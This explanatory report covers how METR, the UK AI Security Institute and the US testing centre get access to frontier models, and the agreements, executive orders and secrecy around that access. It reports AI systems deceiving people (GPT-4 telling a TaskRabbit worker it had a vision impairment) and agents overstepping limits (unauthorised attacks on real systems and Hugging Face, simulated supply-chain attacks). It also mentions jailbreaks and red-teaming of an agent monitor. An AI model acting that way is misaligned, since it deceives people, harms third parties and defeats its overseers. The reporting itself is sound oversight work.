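# How outside evaluators and government institutes get access to frontier AI models

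## External evaluators and why they depend on developers for access

AI companies sometimes let outside organisations test a new model before its public release. The practice dates from about 2023 and mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. These models are very expensive to train, and only a few developers make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers also test their own models and publish the results at release in a report called a system card. The best-known external evaluators are METR, a US nonprofit; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI); and a testing centre in the US Commerce Department. All three depend largely on the developer's consent for access, so what they can find out depends on what the developer agrees to show them.

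### Why an outsider needs permission

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, examine its inner workings and train it further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Some developers publish their weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, partly because a competitor with a copy would benefit from the training without paying for it, and partly because nobody can recall a stolen copy or restore its safeguards. Customers send text to those servers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, and receive only the reply.

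After a model is released, an outsider can buy an account and test the product on the same terms as any other customer, but those terms limit the testing. The developer usually hides or summarises the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and may block an account that asks a long series of questions about nerve agents. Outsiders can test an unreleased model, or one used only inside the company, only if the developer agrees to give them access.

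METR lists fifteen reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. It marks twelve as partnerships with the developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights. A partnership does not always mean early access. For example, METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-4o came out in August 2024, about three months after the model did.

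### The three main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on course to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. For most of its history, METR measured what agents can do, from small code edits to AI research without human help. It now also studies whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and stop them. Donors fund this work. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free model access from them.

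The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It covers a wider range than METR, including whether models can help with cyberattacks, how strong their safeguards against misuse are, whether they can copy themselves or evade control, and how they influence people's views. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the government renamed it in February 2025, ministers told the UK Parliament that it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* describes a 2026 reorganisation that moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

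The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was called CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, especially those related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, and it needs no one's permission when the weights are public, as with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

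The centre is small for its job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Unlike METR, both government bodies have working connections to their countries' defence and intelligence services. These connections matter when evaluators assess how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

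### One evaluation from agreement to release

Most evaluations before release go through similar stages. METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it published on 26 June 2026, is a useful example because METR listed what it received.

The evaluator and the developer begin with an agreement, which usually requires the evaluator to keep information confidential. METR (2026) worked under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA). METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also limits what evaluators can share with their own colleagues. Only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know which developer they are working with and when the tests will run, and they use codenames for these details.

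The developer then opens an account and decides which version of the model the evaluator gets. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point in training, and an early one may be weaker than what customers eventually get. Evaluators often want a helpful-only model, which refuses little or nothing, because when a model declines to discuss a pathogen, they learn little about what it could tell someone who got past the refusal. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests a copy without the usual guardrails. It also let METR read the raw chain of thought.

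Developers give evaluators some kind of briefing along with the account. A high score means less if the model was trained on similar problems, and only the developer can know whether it was. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness, the software through which the model runs commands and edits files. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for an earlier assessment.

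The evaluator runs its tasks during the test window. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. METR used its Time Horizon suite, a set of software tasks that it rates by how long each would take a skilled person.

The evaluator writes up its findings, and the developer reads the draft to catch errors and remove confidential material. How much power this gives the developer depends on the agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. METR had more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks at several companies. It sent the participating companies a draft a week before publication and told them that this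 was notice, not a request for approval, although redactions had already removed some supporting detail. A government institute may publish nothing and report only to the developer and to officials.

The developer decides whether to release the model. The UK AISI describes its role as supporting companies' safety-related decisions. An evaluator that finds something alarming can argue for a delay, but a voluntary agreement gives it no power to order one, and an NDA may prevent it from warning anyone else.

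### GPT-4, Claude and the Bletchley promises

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave the team access to several versions of the model. ARC Evals wanted to know whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) later named this ability autonomous replication and adaptation.

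OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the team wrapped the model in a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The team then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account for a language-model API, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. Tasks included phishing a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server. In one trial, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

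ARC Evals found the early versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. The team could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for the tasks, and did not have the version that OpenAI later released, which could take in more text at once and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC Evals would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either. ARC Evals later ran the launch version, which completed three more tasks than the early one had but still fell well short of replication.

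ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's Claude in this period. It became a separate nonprofit under the name METR in December 2023.

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed government involvement in testing the next generation of models. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, calls for tests both before and after release that look for dangers to national security, public safety and society. It also says that governments plan to build their own testing capacity and to share results with countries where a model is due for release. Britain launched its institute at the summit, and the institute's first milestone was to be ready for the models expected in 2024.

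The summit documents differ on how firm this promise was. In its summary of the whole summit, the UK government (2023) wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" before release. In the session statement, the same participants only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to carry out the plans. They set no penalties and did not list what a developer must hand over. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the deal was voluntary or binding. What followed fits the weaker reading better, since the government institutes still had to settle terms with each developer.

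### Evaluation, audit, red-teaming and regulation

News reports and policy papers often use these words interchangeably, and METR has had trouble with the word "auditor". An early version of the ARC Evals website floated the idea of certifying companies that met voluntary safety standards, which may have encouraged people to think of it as an auditor. In 2024 METR published a correction saying that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Because of the NDA, METR had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect the release, and METR had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. METR said it wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access but did not yet have any.

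An evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. In an audit, someone independent checks a company's claims or conduct against a standard and reports to the people relying on the answer. An auditor therefore needs a right to see the evidence and some freedom to disclose the verdict, and METR had neither in 2023.

In 2026 AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of frontier AI, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, without seeing the model's weights itself. AVERI alone graded the answers. But its report to Google was confidential and no safety score was published, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The public therefore learned that an independent test was possible, but learned very little about Gemini.

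Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails, as when a cybersecurity team plays the intruder. OpenAI has used the term more loosely, as it acknowledged in a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, and it counted ARC's work as "expert red teaming". METR called the same few weeks of testing a pilot evaluation, and people who had heard about it second-hand called it an audit. METR's *Updates* for October 2026 describes a clearer case of red-teaming. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Such attacks can prove that a weakness exists, but if they fail, the system may be sound or the attackers may have needed more time.

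Regulation depends on legal power. The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. The US centre for AI also runs tests, but it helps industry write voluntary standards, and it sees unreleased models when developers agree to show them.

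## Agreements with the UK AI Security Institute

British law gives the UK AISI no power to demand a model or delay its release. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do if the institute judged that a new model might help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government believes in regulating AI at the point of use. The only act of Parliament named in the answer, the Procurement Act 2023, can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts but cannot keep a model off the market. Six months earlier another minister, Clark (2025), gave much the same reply in *AI Security Institute* when asked directly about statutory powers for the institute.

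Ministers have since become less definite about legislation. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that it could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Later that month OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A parliamentary committee then asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In early August the government had still not committed to a law.

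### What developers have signed

Instead of a statute, the government has memoranda of understanding, which are non-binding statements of what two parties intend to do. In 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, signed separate memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each has a few lines about work with the institute but deals mostly with other subjects, such as AI in public services, scientific research and data centres.

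Anthropic signed first, in February. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides committed to continuing an existing research collaboration on AI systems' capabilities and security risks. The memorandum contains no promise to supply a model before or after release. OpenAI's commitments, from July, are even looser. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists things the partnership "may include", among them a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, but it doesn't promise model access either.

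Google DeepMind went further in December. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and share information about security risks, economic effects and signs that AI progress is speeding up. The memorandum does not define "priority", which could mean access before release or only access ahead of other users to a model already on sale. It runs for 36 months and, like the other two, is voluntary and not legally binding.

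On the same day, Google DeepMind and the institute announced a second memorandum, on research. Its first topics include AI's effects on the economy and ways to monitor a model's chain of thought. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, said it would share its proprietary models, data and ideas. The institute's notice, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions data and ideas but not models. Isaac and Larter also wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since November 2023, two years before either memorandum, so signed agreements are a poor guide to which companies give access.

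Microsoft joined on 5 May 2026. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both the UK AISI and the US centre, including joint work to test Microsoft's frontier models. The UK agreement covers methods for measuring high-risk capabilities and for checking whether safeguards work. It also covers how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations, which AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes as research into "societal resilience". Neither announcement includes the text of the agreement or a commitment to supply models before release. Microsoft said it wanted the arrangement because testing for national security risks takes expertise that only these institutes and the agencies they work with have.

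### What the government keeps confidential

None of the three published memoranda contains practical terms, such as which version of a model the institute receives, how long it has access, or who may read the results. All three allow for separate binding agreements, which could set these terms privately.

The government is also reluctant to reveal which companies' models the institute has had access to. Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and in January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities, although the institute tries to publish results where it can. In March, Narayan (2026) used the same words in reply to a question about Grok, xAI's model.

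By July the minister, Narayan, was more forthcoming and told Parliament that the institute already received the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek. Meta and xAI were not on that list, though both had backed government testing at Bletchley. This suggests, but does not prove, that they were not giving the same access.

The secrecy makes it hard to hold anyone responsible when a model causes harm. In an exchange recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official report, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. If the institute had tested Grok, its tests may have missed the problem, or xAI may have ignored a warning. If xAI never supplied the model, the problem was lack of access. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, but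 Parliament cannot tell which one happened because the government refuses to discuss Grok.

### Early access and the joint tests of 2024

The institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. In April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to this. OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access to their next models, and Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a pre-release test by the institute. The two accounts are compatible, since early work on Google's Gemini models would count as having begun testing. But six months after the Bletchley summit, most of the developers that had backed testing there had not yet given the institute pre-release access.

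Britain and the United States agreed that same month to work together. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* sets out a plan for shared methods, staff exchanges and at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. The British institute, AISI, wrote in its own announcement that the two bodies would also "share model access".

They then tested two unreleased models together, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, whose full version came out on 5 December. The UK AISI lists both as joint pre-deployment evaluations and dates its posts on them 19 November and 18 December, two to four weeks after the models' release.

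The institutes tested both models on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tried to defeat Claude's safeguards, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that were already public worked in most cases. The American testers gave o1 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best of the earlier models used for comparison. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources were limited. They measured each model mainly against others already on the market, which can show whether a release adds to the danger but cannot establish that the model is safe.

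### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later tests were more numerous, and published accounts of them differ in what they reveal about access. In November 2025 the UK AISI published alignment tests, which look for signs that a model would act against its developer's or user's intentions. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "a pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. The phrase shows that Anthropic supplied a checkpoint before launch, though not necessarily the version it later released.

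In spring 2026 the institute measured the hacking ability of two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview did somewhat better than earlier models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and much better on simulated attacks that require many steps. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations.

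Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards, in June 2026. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government used this early access to tell companies and regulators what precautions to take, working with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on defending computer systems.

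One peer in that debate said that the institute had also found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that might let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister did not dispute the account but did not accept the proposal, replying that existing regulators were best placed to manage the risks in their own sectors.

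The fullest description in these records of the institute's working conditions became public because a test went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran 122 cyber tests on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, during which some of the AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and systems. eWeek reported that the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. An ordinary customer could not have done this. The July tests therefore show that the institute had unusually deep access to models that were already out, in addition to the early access shown by the June tests.

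OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. On 28 September, the UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install. As in 2024, people outside the company and the institute could not assess the institute's finding until weeks after the system card appeared.

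### The US-first request of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

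Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that OpenAI and Anthropic were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". In June, however, the British institute tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before launch, which seems inconsistent with that policy unless American testers had finished first.

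The US government had already begun to control who could use new models. In June it forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and for a time the models were unavailable everywhere. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The September request extended this control to an allied government's testers.

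Reports differ on which models the companies held back. The best-supported case is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Stan reported that Anthropic did not give it to the institute and had announced it was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three models the companies launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly also described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The first was presumably Mythos 5.1. Neither company confirmed Kelly's account.

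Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but had said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, director of the UK AISI, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

The White House reversed its position within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Reuters relayed this in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and had no immediate response from President Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the Telegraph credited private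 lobbying by Narayan for the change. It also lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models the institute could see again, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is unclear from either account of the reversal whether American testers must still go first, or whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Britain did not respond by giving the institute a legal right to models. The legal changes that Narayan was preparing to announce on 12 October would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, but would not require developers to supply anything.

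### Relying on foreign suppliers

Britain depends on other countries for the models its institute is meant to test. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* estimates that Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the party to its memorandum with DSIT is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. If Butcher's account is right, US restrictions applied to the institute despite that memorandum's promise of priority access.

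The main benefit of a voluntary agreement is time. The government could warn British companies about Mythos 5 before attackers were able to use it. Without early access, the institute could test only released products and models with public weights. It found in July 2026 that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the institute waited for open models to catch up, it would therefore learn about a danger months after it had arrived.

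Making the arrangement binding would only partly solve the problem. A contract might have helped in September, when the White House made a request, because Anthropic could have pointed to its obligations. It would have been of little use in June, when, according to the University of Oxford, US export controls forced the company to suspend access. A British law could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain, but a developer caught between two governments might then leave Britain out of the launch. British firms would then have to defend themselves against attackers using a model that was unavailable to the firms. Such a law would also have to specify what a test covers because, as eWeek pointed out, a model on its own differs from an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. The voluntary system has allowed the institute to test agents with the developers' filters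 off without a statute first having to provide for it.

The UK institute is much better funded than its American counterpart, and developers such as Microsoft say they want its expertise. That gives both the companies and the US government a reason to keep it involved, and may have made Narayan's lobbying easier. But the institute now needs permission from both the developer and the US government for its most important work, and it lost the US government's permission for several weeks even though its agreements had not changed.

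## Agreements with the US government's testing centre

The US centre cannot compel a developer to hand over a model either. It gets access by signing an agreement with each developer. The number of developers with agreements rose from two in August 2024 to five in May 2026, when no statute guaranteed that the centre would continue to exist. Soon afterwards, the centre reportedly had to stop publishing what it learned about leading models, and the White House became more involved in running it.

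### From two developers to five

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* summarises them as covering joint safety assessments and research into reducing risk. By December, the centre and the UK AISI had tested an unreleased model from each company.

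President Trump repealed many of the Biden administration's AI policies within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (O'Brien, 2026), but the centre survived. When the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the centre's name that June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The centre's work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put the centre in charge of national security assessments of AI models.

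The centre then renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the plan and Lutnick's instructions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced this on 5 May 2026, along with new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It doesn't explain what changed in the older agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic now give the government more than they did in 2024.

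Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, but this is true only if Meta is not counted as a major frontier developer. The agreement with xAI is the most surprising of the three, because a British minister did not include xAI when listing the companies that were giving the UK AISI early access.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. A day earlier, news outlets had reported that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. That prospect may have made voluntary testing more attractive to the companies, although they had presumably been negotiating for some time.

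Anthropic kept its agreement with the centre during a public dispute with the Pentagon. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called that decision "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still active in May. The dispute also affected the centre, where Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, even though Burns had given up equity in the company to take the post. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that make them, so a centre that rules out people with that background will find it harder to hire experts.

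### What the agreements cover

Under the agreements, the centre can test models before and after release and do research with the developers. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not break the figure down by developer or say how many tests took place before release.

Developers "frequently" give the centre versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the centre convenes from across the government. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is useful when the right answer is secret. For example, a tester without a security clearance may be unable to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work.

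NIST's aims for these tests go beyond assessing safety and include voluntary product improvements and a clear government understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". Developers can get advice from government specialists they could not hire. In return, officials learn how capable each company's next model is before its customers and competitors do.

NIST's announcement leaves out most of the practical terms. It doesn't specify how long before release the centre receives a model, or whether its testers can read the chain of thought or examine the weights. It also doesn't explain who can block publication of a result, or what happens if the centre finds a model dangerous and the developer wants to release it anyway.

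The announcement also omits how long the government may keep the testers' prompts, the model's replies or any copy of the model. A developer would want all of these deleted, especially if they came from a version without safeguards and sit on a classified network that its own staff cannot inspect. But testers have a reason to keep them, since they may need to recheck an old result when a later model behaves unexpectedly. The agreements may well settle this, but the public cannot see how.

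### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a second route to early access. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but told reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to O'Brien.

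The order covers one kind of danger, "advanced cyber capabilities". It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director at the White House.

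Within the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

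The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. If a company planned to give a new model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October, the government could have it from about 1 September, and the public might wait until November. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the terms of the order.

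The order also requires the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Department of Homeland Security must help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These provisions indicate that the government wants early access partly so that defenders can use a model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

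The order does not mention the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, lead the work. They must consult the Commerce Department, among others, through the director of NIST. In May, NIST had described the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, the order assigned the most urgent part of that testing to the NSA, an intelligence agency. The centre's agreements still matter for biological and chemical risks, which the order does not cover.

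The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for new models, so a developer can legally refuse to take part. Refusing may still be unwise, because the government can pressure a company in other ways, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic that same month.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the AI model evaluation framework was finished by its 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 4 August, White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that the administration had no plans to publish it.

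Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about such meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on several of them, reported that the framework applies only to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition, and it states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

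This account differs a little from the order, which defines a covered model by its hacking ability alone. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, or it could loosely describe the same cyber threshold. Stanciuc describes the tests only as cybersecurity assessments, which fits the order better.

The order explains only part of the secrecy. It classifies the measuring process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified too. But the order does not classify the framework, which policymakers had expected to see. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) listed the identity of the trusted partners among the open questions. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose when companies would start using the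 framework.

By early September 2026, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework's release, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still unreleased on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records, and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). There is no sign that the government had published the framework by early December 2026.

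### The halt to public reports and the new reporting line

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The original story relied on unnamed sources, but later events support it. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the centre had not resumed publishing them by November.

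After the centre tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, anyone could read the scores and debate whether the test was good. For later models, outsiders have to rely on the developer's system card or a foreign institute, though officials and developers can still learn the results privately.

Meanwhile, the centre kept losing its leaders. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became the centre's acting director. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

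The centre's latest name, CAISSI, comes from Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The centre had changed its name from CAISI by 12 October.

The centre's reporting line changed less openly. According to The Information, as summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), around April Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information also reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. In November,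 two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither describes a formal transfer of the centre out of the Commerce Department.

### The White House accord

The White House also obtained a promise about outside evaluators. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino reports that it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

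- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these groups

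The centre mainly measures what a model can do, which it can learn by running the model. Under the third layer, an outsider would instead judge whether a company's controls work. To do that, the outsider would have to see how the company monitors its models, what problems it has found and whether it has fixed them. A developer could not meet this pledge properly just by giving someone an account and a few weeks to test.

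Mascellino's summary of the accord mentions no minimum level of access, no deadline, no duty to publish the evaluator's conclusions and no rule about who picks or pays the evaluator. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is so loose that a company might satisfy it with a narrow review by a consultant it chose. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to ABC News, the administration had not explained by November how it would check whether they were doing so.

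Still, the accord commits Meta to some form of outside assessment, though Meta was not one of the five companies with a testing agreement in May. It also sets a public standard that journalists and shareholders can hold the signatories to, unlike the unpublished framework.

### Secrecy and speed against outside checks

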